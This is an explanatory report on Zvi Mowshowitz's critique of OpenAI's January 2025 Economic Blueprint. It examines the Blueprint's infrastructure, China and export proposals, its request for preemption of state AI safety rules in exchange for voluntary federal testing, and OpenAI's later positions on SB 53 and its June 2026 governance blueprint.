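# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of OpenAI's January 2025 Economic Blueprint

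## What did OpenAI's Economic Blueprint say, and who is Zvi Mowshowitz?

On 13 January 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *AI in America: OpenAI's Economic Blueprint*, a 15-page list of things it wanted from the US government. The Blueprint covers national security, rules for AI products, and the building of data centers and power supply. Within days Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI and its dangers, published a long reply, *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*. He accepted most of the individual requests but condemned the document.

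### The Blueprint

OpenAI published the Blueprint a week before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president on 20 January. Nover (2025), reporting for the news outlet GZERO the day after its release, treated the proposals as demands on the federal government under Trump. He also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, as other technology executives had.

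OpenAI wrote the Blueprint mainly for American policymakers. OpenAI (2025) announced that Altman would hold an event in Washington on 30 January to preview the state of AI, followed by a campaign in the states. Foreign governments were a secondary audience, and the foreword calls the Blueprint "a place to begin with allies around the world".

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed that foreword, but the Blueprint presents its proposals as the company's position. Lehane argued that America must act now to get the benefits of AI and keep autocrats from shaping it. He compared AI with the early car industry, which he said Britain stifled and America helped. The next page, headed "Where We Stand", lists five positions, including that AI is a race America "can and must win", that $175 billion of waiting investment will go to China-backed projects if the US does not attract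 it, and that rules for AI should apply nationwide. Three chapters follow.

"Competitiveness and Security" is about frontier models, a term OpenAI limits to the leading large language models. OpenAI wanted the federal government to lead a strategy for protecting these models against misuse and espionage, exporting them to allies while limiting exports to adversaries, and finding alternatives to a "growing patchwork" of state and international regulation. Federal agencies would brief companies on security threats, share expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and help companies get access to classified computing clusters for safety testing. Companies could choose a voluntary pathway, in which they would test models with the government in return for exemption from some state regulation. OpenAI also asked agencies to adopt AI tools and suggested that AI companies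 form a consortium to work with the national security community.

In "Rules of the Road", OpenAI discussed the people who use AI, but directed most of its requests at companies. It said companies should prevent their models from producing child sexual abuse material, including when other developers build on those models. They should also attach provenance data, a record of where a file came from, to all AI-generated images, video and audio. Users should be able to personalize their tools and control their personal data, and should be responsible for what they do with AI. Government and industry would pay for teaching people how to use it. States would serve as "laboratories for democracy", trying out AI in areas like education and healthcare, while the federal government led on national security.

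In the chapter "Infrastructure as Destiny," OpenAI named chips, data, energy and talent as the resources that decide who leads in AI, and predicted that construction would create tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs. The chapter's ten proposals include faster permits and federal backstops, which are government promises, such as purchase commitments, that lower the risk of a private investment.

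Lehane called the Blueprint a "living document", and OpenAI revised it once within weeks. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), the version of 20 February 2025, keeps the January text almost word for word and adds three proposals on training and schools. Under these proposals, Congress would expand 529 plans, which are tax-favored savings accounts for education, to cover more courses for people such as electricians, construction workers and AI researchers. Governments would reward companies for helping to build a shared pipeline of training programs. States and localities would make it easier for schools to buy AI tools. The requests about state regulation did not change.

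### Preemption and safe harbors

Much of the quarrel over the Blueprint is about who may regulate AI companies. American states have a general power to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, so they can regulate AI without waiting for Congress. But under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, a principle called preemption.

The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, which Congress writes into a statute, from implied preemption, which courts infer. Courts infer it when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state law, as in nuclear safety, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals or makes it impossible to obey both governments. Supporters of broad preemption usually cite uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents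 answer that states can experiment and are more accountable to voters.

To judge OpenAI's request for preemption, it helps to know what usually comes with it. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that when Congress removed state rules on earlier technologies, it typically put a federal rule in their place. When food manufacturers wanted relief from differing state labeling bills around 1990, Congress wrote tough federal label rules that states could enforce but not change. But after Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state laws and substituted a much milder federal standard. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field without also creating a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved.

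A safe harbor is a narrower kind of protection, available only to those who meet its conditions. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, describes it as a rule that certain facts comply with the law and will bring no penalty. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *What Is a Safe Harbor?*, gives the example of American copyright law, which limits the liability of online services for what their users do, including what they store there. OpenAI's voluntary pathway would combine a safe harbor with preemption, which would be the reward for companies that took part, so Mowshowitz called it a "fully optional safe harbor".

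### SB 1047

OpenAI and Mowshowitz had already taken opposite sides on SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would at first have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of those models trained further at a cost above $10 million. It addressed "critical harm": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of comparable gravity.

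Before training such a model, a developer would have had to

- secure it against theft and misuse,
- be able to shut down every copy under its control,
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a redacted copy.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and the bill forbade release if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. The legislature also specified that the law would not apply where federal law preempted it.

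OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve America's lead (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section and supported it, calling it the best "light-touch bill" its supporters would ever get. He thought its main effect would be transparency, because outsiders could inspect a company's safety plan and test results and put pressure on a company whose plan was poor.

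Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by cost and size, though smaller specialized models might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He disagreed that the matter belonged to the federal government alone, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI published the Blueprint three and a half months later.

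### Zvi Mowshowitz

Mowshowitz writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He says on its welcome page that it began with essays on how to think well, became a weekly chronicle of Covid in 2020, and then turned to AI. He considers himself a member of the rationalist community, which places great value on updating beliefs based on evidence and was heavily influenced by the essays of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He does not consider himself an effective altruist, a label often applied to people who share his worries about AI.

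The chief worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Mowshowitz says everyone will die unless people solve a number of "impossibly hard problems on the first try".

Mowshowitz has long been interested in what people's words reveal about their motives. One of his favorite ideas, "simulacra levels", starts from the sentence "there is a lion across the river". The speaker may mean that there is a lion, may only want to keep people from crossing, may want to show that he belongs with the fashionable crowd who don't cross, or may have found that the line polls well. Given this interest, Mowshowitz was likely to read a corporate policy paper for the company's motives as well as its proposals.

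Mowshowitz also favors building things on most subjects. He runs Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit funded mostly by readers of his blog. According to Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), most of the easy gains in federal policy lie in getting the government to stop doing harmful things. The group's first target is the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. Its next priorities are reform of NEPA, the law that requires environmental reviews of federal projects and permits, and new energy infrastructure and housing. The group left AI work to other organizations, but it favored monitoring the largest training runs so that the government could impose safety requirements when they became necessary. Mowshowitz therefore already wanted faster permits and more power lines, but he did not want relief from state safety rules.

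### How the critique proceeds

Mowshowitz first criticizes the rhetoric, starting with a social media post in which OpenAI's chief information security officer called AI "the ultimate race". He then turns to the announcement and Lehane's foreword, which he found so cynical that he says reading them made him physically ill.

He turns to the proposals only after that, restating each in a line or two and then giving his reaction, in roughly the order of OpenAI's chapters. Many of his reactions are short and friendly. He responds to the proposal for help with secure facilities for testing models with "Yes, excellent, great." Other proposals puzzle him. He doesn't see why the government should encourage companies to deploy their products widely, since he knows of none that hold back except where foreign rules stop them. In response to the idea of a consortium, he adds that he would like an antitrust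 exemption that lets AI companies agree to slow down or pause for safety.

His comments on "Rules of the Road" were similarly mixed. He agreed with labeling AI-generated media and letting people control their data. He thought AI literacy programs never work but would do little damage. His sharpest objection was to the child safety proposal, which asked companies to take steps to prevent "downstream developers" from using their models to generate abuse material. Mowshowitz read this as in effect a call to ban open-source image models, since nobody knows how to release such a model openly and still prevent that use. The technical point is reasonable, but the ban is his inference. OpenAI addressed the request to companies, asked only for "steps", and elsewhere in the Blueprint asked the government to preserve a "vibrant and innovative open-source community".

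Mowshowitz concluded by identifying two patterns in the Blueprint. The first was a series of requests for public spending on AI. He expected much of this spending to achieve little, but he was not very concerned as long as the sums stayed modest. He was more worried about the second, which he saw as an attempt to use federal policy to defeat safety regulation by states or other countries, leaving only voluntary cooperation in its place.

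Mowshowitz wrote of the Blueprint's specific requests, "a majority of them I actually agree with," but he concluded that "OpenAI wants no enforced constraints on their behavior, and they want our money." He added that he would remember the rhetoric and the broader goals more than any particular proposal.

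## Which infrastructure, spending and China proposals did Mowshowitz support?

Mowshowitz and OpenAI agreed most on infrastructure. He wrote that they "mostly agree on what is to actually be done", though he despised much of the rhetoric. But of the ten individual proposals, he accepted five, was unsure about two and expected three to waste money.

| Proposal | What the Blueprint asks | Who would pay | Mowshowitz's verdict |
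| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on public data | Let AI learn from all publicly available information, but protect creators from unauthorized digital replicas | No public spending | Fine, and probably legal already; the part about replicas puzzled him |
| Digitized government data | Make analog government records machine-readable; developers who use them could help the government analyze them | Government, by implication | Worth doing anyway, though much of the data should stay off the web and out of language models |
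| Compact for AI | Ease access to capital and supply chains among allies, who would adopt common security standards | Not stated | He saw no need for it, and suspected a request for handouts and for permission to build in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| AI Economic Zones | Speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors | Not stated | Worse than faster permits everywhere, but helpful |
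| Local research labs | Require AI companies to give computing power to public universities, for labs that serve local industries | AI companies, for the computing power | Pork-barrel spending |
| Education strategy | Prepare workers and students for AI through local programs in partnership with companies | Not stated | Won't work; better to use AI to remake education itself |
| Research computing | Give scientists and educators computing power and data, for example through a National AI Research Resource | Federal government | An attempt to steer public money to AI companies |
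| New energy technology | Lead in fission, fusion and other new sources | Not stated | "No arguments here" |
| Power and data transmission | Spend far more on lines, approve them faster and connect the regional grids | Federal government | In favor, but approvals matter more than money |
| Federal backstops | Offer purchase commitments and credit enhancements for "high-value AI public works" | Federal government would carry the risk | Unclear, if it means more than power plants, lines and batteries |

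### Permits and money

Most of these judgments depend on what Mowshowitz thought was holding back construction. On transmission, he wrote that dollars "don't seem to me like the bottleneck", though he said he could be convinced otherwise. If a company can pay for a power line but can't get approval, a subsidy won't get the line built sooner. He reasoned the same way about AI in local industries, where he expected regulation and human objections to be the obstacles.

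In *OpenAI #11*, a March 2025 post about OpenAI's next set of requests, Mowshowitz called tax incentives and credit enhancements "an unnecessary handout". He argued that private industry would happily invest once the government removed the obstacles. He made an exception for semiconductor factories, where he thought the government would have to pay.

OpenAI's documents partly support him. In its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US* of 13 November 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that planning, permitting and payment together might be the greatest obstacle to expanding energy for AI. It cited estimates that about 700 gigawatts of solar power, 400 of storage and more than 200 of wind were stuck in backlogs. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a year later, Lehane (2025) mentioned a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years to complete. By his figures,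 the United States added 51 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while China added 429.

But Lehane also described a problem that faster permits would not solve. Critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive because factories could not keep up with demand. He argued that direct federal funding could cut the wait for transformers, cables and other grid parts to months. If he is right, money for equipment supply matters even when a project already has its permits.

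Private money for data centers was plentiful in 2025. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) described a loan of about $10 billion from JPMorgan for one site and $18 billion from a group of mostly Japanese banks for another, in New Mexico. The software company Oracle was the tenant at both sites, so the banks were relying on it to pay the rent. Oracle was leasing the New Mexico site for OpenAI.

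Mowshowitz suspected that the research computing proposal meant the government would buy computing power for scientists and OpenAI would get the business. This was a guess, since the Blueprint doesn't name a supplier, although OpenAI would be an obvious candidate. He wrote that scientists could buy AI the way everyone else does. He also thought Altman wanted public money for Helion, a fusion company Altman has backed, but he didn't mind that.

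Mowshowitz's objection to the research labs does not match the Blueprint's proposal. He called the labs "an attempt to pick our pockets" and said the public shouldn't need to subsidize them. But OpenAI proposed to create them "by requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities", so AI companies, including OpenAI, would bear the only cost mentioned. His objection better fits the November 2024 version, in which states that had spent taxpayers' money on AI infrastructure could demand a share of the computing power for their universities.

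When OpenAI repeated the idea for the labs in March 2025, Mowshowitz said it seemed to be "a tax on AI companies payable to universities". That fairly describes the Blueprint's wording, but it contradicts his January claim that the idea was a handout to AI companies. He may still have been right that the labs were a bad idea, since the Blueprint does not specify who would pay for staff and buildings.

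### The $175 billion argument

OpenAI's case for moving quickly rested on competition with China for investment. Its argument runs as follows:

1. About $175 billion in global funds is waiting for AI infrastructure projects.
2. The funds will soon put this money somewhere.
3. If the United States doesn't attract it, it will go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.
4. Those projects will strengthen the party's influence around the world.
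5. The US government should therefore act fast to attract the money.

Mowshowitz treated this as a threat and did not examine the number. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny*, a September 2024 paper on the economic benefits of data centers. According to a footnote that cites the investment data company Preqin and two industry reports, OpenAI counted infrastructure funds in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. Neither AI nor data centers were among the criteria, though some telecommunications funds may invest in data centers.

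The $175 billion was therefore money that infrastructure investors had not yet committed, and much of it might have gone into ordinary power plants or phone networks. The September paper accurately described it as "global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed", but by January OpenAI described it as money "awaiting investment in AI projects".

The third step is the weakest because the funds have many other options, although the September paper says "There is no third option." A fund could build a wind farm in Spain or a mobile network in Brazil, or keep its money until it found a better investment. The paper reports that China's Digital Silk Road program supported 155 AI-related projects in 64 countries, which is evidence that China pays for AI projects abroad, but not that the funds in OpenAI's sum were likely to join them.

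The $175 billion is also small beside OpenAI's ambitions. The same paper put the cost of a single 5-gigawatt data center at $100 billion, so the sum would not have paid for two. S&P Global (2025) reported that by the end of January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had formed the Stargate Project to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. One of its first funders was MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. MGX had already joined Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a $30 billion AI infrastructure fund, according to Struta (2024). At least some of the foreign money that OpenAI worried about was therefore going to American-led projects before Washington had acted on the Blueprint.

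It is easier to defend the narrower claim that American policy can sometimes draw a particular country's investment away from China. The UAE later agreed to such a bargain, but it wanted chips in return.

### Exports to allies and adversaries

The Blueprint's export policy reflects the same view of China. OpenAI wanted rules that would let companies securely share frontier models with allies and partners, so that developers there would build on American technology instead of technology funded by the Chinese Communist Party. It also wanted to limit exports to adversary nations that might misuse the models or "co-opt the IP".

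In the same item, OpenAI asked the government to preserve the open-source community. This aim is in tension with the limits on adversaries, because once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people in any country can copy them. The Blueprint does not say whether the limits would apply to models with published weights.

Mowshowitz did not comment on the export proposal in January. In March, after OpenAI proposed that America and its allies ban Chinese AI infrastructure, he compared the idea to the Jones Act, a shipping law his nonprofit wants to repeal. He thought banning competitors could destroy an industry's ability to compete. When the head of the oil company Saudi Aramco praised the Chinese model DeepSeek, Mowshowitz said American companies should offer him something better. He also had doubts about digitized government data, because it would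 give American developers no advantage if China could use it too.

### Building in the UAE

Mowshowitz had good reason to suspect that the Compact for AI was meant to let Altman build in the UAE, although the Blueprint's description of the compact refers to "US allies and partner nations" without naming the UAE. Two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed a compact for the Western Hemisphere that could later extend to "the UAE and others in that region to establish AI data centers". S&P Global also noted that Altman had said in February 2024 that he was talking to the UAE government and others about raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion for chip production.

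Four months after the Blueprint, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the project Mowshowitz had wanted, a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the work, and its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion.

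Mowshowitz's other worry about the Compact, that it would bring handouts, has less support here, because Emirati money would flow to America. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE gained access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. The two governments made the deal between themselves, without the wider alliance that OpenAI had proposed.

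Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported that by September Emirati officials were planning to spread the larger campus over several sites, protect it with air defenses and put some of it underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and people briefed on the project expected the first phase to continue with some changes.

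In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi in early November. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) added that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

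### Federal guarantees for data centers

Mowshowitz said he was confused about what OpenAI meant by federal backstops, beyond power plants, transmission lines and batteries. The Blueprint is fairly clear about the tools. With a purchase commitment, the government might promise to buy electricity from a plant that hasn't been built yet, so lenders know it will have a customer. A credit enhancement, such as a loan guarantee, makes borrowing cheaper by reducing what lenders stand to lose if the borrower can't pay.

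The Blueprint is much less clear about what the government would support with these tools. In the November 2024 version, OpenAI referred to "high-cost energy infrastructure projects", but in January it wrote more broadly of "AI infrastructure" and gave new energy sources only as an example. Readers could not tell whether data centers would qualify, so Mowshowitz had some reason to be confused.

That question became a public dispute in November 2025, days after Lehane sent the White House his submission of 27 October. He wanted the country to add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year, and asked for several kinds of financial help:

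- an extension of the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to the makers of chip supplies, grid parts and AI servers, and to AI data centers
- grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially of metals, chip materials and grid parts
- federal loans and grants for transmission lines
- a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other raw materials

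He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would set up data centers for secret government work. He requested the tax credit for commercial data centers, but not loan guarantees.

On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further and told a business conference that government loan guarantees for the buildout could help attract investment, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quotes her as wanting a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". She retracted the remark after fierce criticism.

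Altman replied the next day: "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He said OpenAI had discussed guarantees with the government only for chip factories and had not formally applied for any (The Star, *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. Altman said OpenAI "should fail" if it made mistakes it couldn't fix (techpartner.news, *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*).

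Altman's denial matches the October submission, but it is narrower than it seems. OpenAI had asked ten days earlier for a tax credit, which also moves part of a data center's cost to taxpayers. In a later post, quoted in Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy*, Altman described the submission as ideas for supporting "domestic supply chain/manufacturing", a description that omits the data centers.

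Senator Elizabeth Warren erred in the other direction. In a letter to Sacks and the White House science office, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she correctly noted the request for a data center tax credit. But she wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its commercial data centers, whereas Lehane had suggested using that law for manufacturers and the reserve of raw materials. Warren asked the White House to disclose by 1 December any plan for an "explicit or implicit backstop".

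In 2026 OpenAI found a private guarantor in Nvidia. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia might back OpenAI's lease of a huge data center site in Ohio. OpenAI was unprofitable and had no investment-grade credit rating, so the site's developer, SoftBank's energy subsidiary, could borrow on better terms with Nvidia's backing. In August the companies agreed on a guarantee of up to $105 billion for the first phase, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

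In exchange, Nvidia became the site's exclusive chip supplier (Hess, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*, 2026). Nvidia's guarantee covers the value of the data centers but not OpenAI's rent, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said it would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

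The Ohio deal fits Mowshowitz's view that private companies would pay for data centers without a federal handout. It also suggests that he underrated the financing problem, because OpenAI needed a much stronger company to back it. However, Gardizy and colleagues reported that the government controls the site's power supply, which Japan is funding under a trade deal, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the electricity. Mowshowitz had welcomed government help with power in his comment on federal backstops, but wrote that "the other stuff" was probably not the government's job.

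## Did the Blueprint ask for exemption from safety regulation?

The Blueprint did ask for exemption from some state safety rules. On page 8, it proposed a voluntary pathway in which companies developing large language models would define evaluations with the government, test models and exchange information. In return, they would receive preemption from state regulations, but only on the kinds of risk that national security agencies deal with, a limit that Mowshowitz left out.

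### How the exchange would work

Suppose a state requires every developer of a frontier model to write and follow a safety plan against biological misuse, such as using the model to make a pathogen. Company A joins the pathway, where federal experts help it design tests for biological risk and it shares the results with them. A no longer has to obey the state law, because biological threats are among the risks that national security agencies handle. Company B, which stays out of the pathway, has no federal tests to run but must still comply with the state law.

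If the state also had a law against AI systems that discriminate in hiring, like the one Colorado passed in 2024, A and B would both have to obey it, because national security agencies don't deal with hiring. Mowshowitz wrote only that OpenAI wanted "preemption from state-by-state regulations", which a reader could easily take to include the discrimination law.

The exemption's exact limit is unclear because OpenAI did not list the risks that the agencies would handle. SB 1047 covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, which clearly belong on such a list, but also damage by models acting with little human oversight, which may not. OpenAI also did not say whether the exemption would protect companies from lawsuits, or whether companies that stopped cooperating would lose it.

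### "Less than zero" regulation

Mowshowitz's phrase "fully optional safe harbor" is accurate in that no company would have to join. But he added that companies could ignore the federal process "when inconvenient". OpenAI offered the exemption in return for cooperation, so a company that didn't cooperate presumably wouldn't get it. In a state with a strict safety law, a company would have to choose between the state's rules and the federal tests. It could avoid both only where the state had no such law.

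The bigger weakness is that a company would earn the exemption by taking part, whatever the tests found. If the tests showed that A's model gave substantial help with making a pathogen, the agencies would, according to OpenAI, work with the company on "mitigations". OpenAI did not say who could stop the release if the mitigations failed. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable. Mowshowitz noticed the gap and complained that the aim was to support companies' safeguards rather than to find out whether a model was "a responsible thing to release".

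Mowshowitz summed up the proposal as a request for "actively less than zero Federal regulations on safety". The reasoning is that it would add no federal duties and remove some state ones. For catastrophic risks from frontier models, this is true of the proposal as written, because OpenAI named no binding federal safety rule to replace the state rules. But almost no such state rules existed in January 2025. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and no other state had passed a comparable law, so the exemption would mainly have affected future laws.

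"Less than zero" is too harsh for the Blueprint as a whole. OpenAI accepted that developers should follow "clear, common-sense standards" and be held responsible when they don't, and it expected the government to impose some disclosure requirements. But it left these obligations vague and was quite specific about the exemption.

Mowshowitz also didn't address OpenAI's best argument, that federal agencies have classified intelligence about weapons and the people trying to build them. Tests that draw on this intelligence might catch dangers that a company's own safety plan would miss. But this supports federal testing, not preemption, since a company could take the federal tests and still send California a safety plan. To justify the exchange, OpenAI needed to show that companies wouldn't volunteer without a reward, or that state rules would interfere with the federal work. It said only that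 the patchwork of rules could hurt American competitiveness.

The scheme might also have had a constitutional problem. If Congress may not block state laws without regulating private parties itself, as Fu and Phillips-Robins explained, a purely voluntary program might not have been enough. Congress would probably have had to write the exemption as a federal right for companies that met certain conditions, which OpenAI had not specified.

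### The security and child safety proposals

Mowshowitz did not object to most of the security program around the pathway. He welcomed the threat briefings, the CBRN expertise, the secure testing facilities and a proposal that the government share the main results of its tests of American and foreign models.

He also thought the government should help companies evaluate their models, but should not give them the exemption in exchange. He would have counted the transparency proposal as "another big positive" if OpenAI had made clear that the disclosures should mostly be about safety.

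Mowshowitz was suspicious of the proposal for safety standards that other nations would recognize. He wrote that he would have been "all for this" in a different document, but here he took it as a plan to stop other countries from imposing safety requirements. The Blueprint partly supports this reading, since OpenAI wanted alternatives to international as well as state regulation. But he didn't mention that it also proposed an international coalition to develop shared safety standards.

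On child safety, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was asking for too much. Whether the clause would ban open image models depends on what counts as taking steps to prevent abuse. A company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, other developers can retrain the model not to refuse. Removing abuse images from the training data makes misuse harder but not impossible. Developers of open models could therefore comply with a law that required reasonable steps but not with one that required success, and OpenAI's wording is closer to the first.

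### Which dangers did OpenAI mention?

On reaching page 7, Mowshowitz remarked that OpenAI had not yet acknowledged that AI might have any downsides, "let alone existential risks". He was wrong about the downsides, because the Blueprint had by then mentioned minimizing AI's harms (page 2), protecting people from "actual harms" (page 6), and misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states (page 7). It mentions CBRN threats on page 8.

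The second half is right. The Blueprint never mentions human extinction or the loss of human control over AI in its 15 pages. A policymaker who read only the Blueprint would have learned that AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but not that some researchers expect it to be dangerous whoever uses it.

OpenAI had told the public much more in its 2018 Charter, where it worried about AI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because the Charter was about a race between developers and the Blueprint was about one between countries. But a company that fears a race would normally warn a government about the danger before urging it to win one.

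The Blueprint contrasts more sharply with Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses, along with safety standards and independent audits. Under his plan, the government could have stopped a dangerous release. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it could still say that it wanted federal regulation instead of state regulation. The Blueprint, published five months later, proposed a voluntary federal safety scheme.

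OpenAI did have its own rule for withholding models. Under the Preparedness Framework it published in December 2023, it rated models for dangers in cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would not release a model that still rated above "medium" with safeguards in place, or further develop one that still rated "critical". In the Blueprint, OpenAI called this framework "sector-leading" but did not propose that the government make anything like it compulsory.

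Other AI companies were moving the same way. That March, Axios (2025) introduced an interview with Lehane by reporting that top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting the policies they needed to grow and beat China. OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending also rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

In the critique, Mowshowitz only alluded to this history, saying that he had dealt with similar rhetoric during the fight over SB 1047. In March he praised OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave and its statement on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), and he thought its decisions about releasing models had been "mostly fine in practice". But he called its lobbying and public relations departments "consistently terrible". His complaint was therefore that OpenAI's lobbyists were fighting rules that would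 make the company work on safety, not that it had stopped doing so.

### From the March 2025 submission to SB 53

OpenAI made the request more openly on 13 March 2025, in a submission to the White House. Lehane (2025) put preemption first among his proposals and complained of 781 AI bills in the states. He proposed that the government work with companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and give those that took part "liability protections", including preemption from state rules on frontier model security. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

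Mowshowitz read this as a demand for "exemption from all liability" and for no federal requirements. He was again right that the scheme was entirely voluntary, but he exaggerated the exemption. Lehane offered protection only to participants and did not say that it would cover every kind of liability. Mowshowitz also complained that the proposal made no legal sense, though Lehane had at least acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

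Congress did not act, but California passed SB 53, a lighter law than SB 1047 by the same state senator. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described it as a law that OpenAI opposed. In August 2025, before the bill passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This request resembled the voluntary pathway and was not an endorsement of the bill. Lehane's account fits OpenAI's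 position after the law passed better than its position before.

### The June 2026 blueprint

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was asking for compulsory federal rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response. They would also have to hire outside auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect their model weights from theft.

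OpenAI later named the dangers it had left out in January 2025, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), but it still wanted preemption in exchange.

| | January 2025 Blueprint | March 2025 submission | June 2026 blueprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
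| State laws to preempt | Those on risks that national security agencies handle | Those on frontier model security | Those on the same frontier safety risks as the federal law |
| Who would benefit | Companies that take part | Companies that take part | All companies the state laws would have covered |
| Liability for harm | Not addressed in the exchange | Protections for companies that take part | No "blanket safe harbors" |
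| Federal power to stop a release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | CAISI would have none |

The last row shows how much of the January problem remained. OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments", and that a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. In its markup of the document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment allowed. It also noted that OpenAI had not defined "severe risk", though several of the duties depended on that term.

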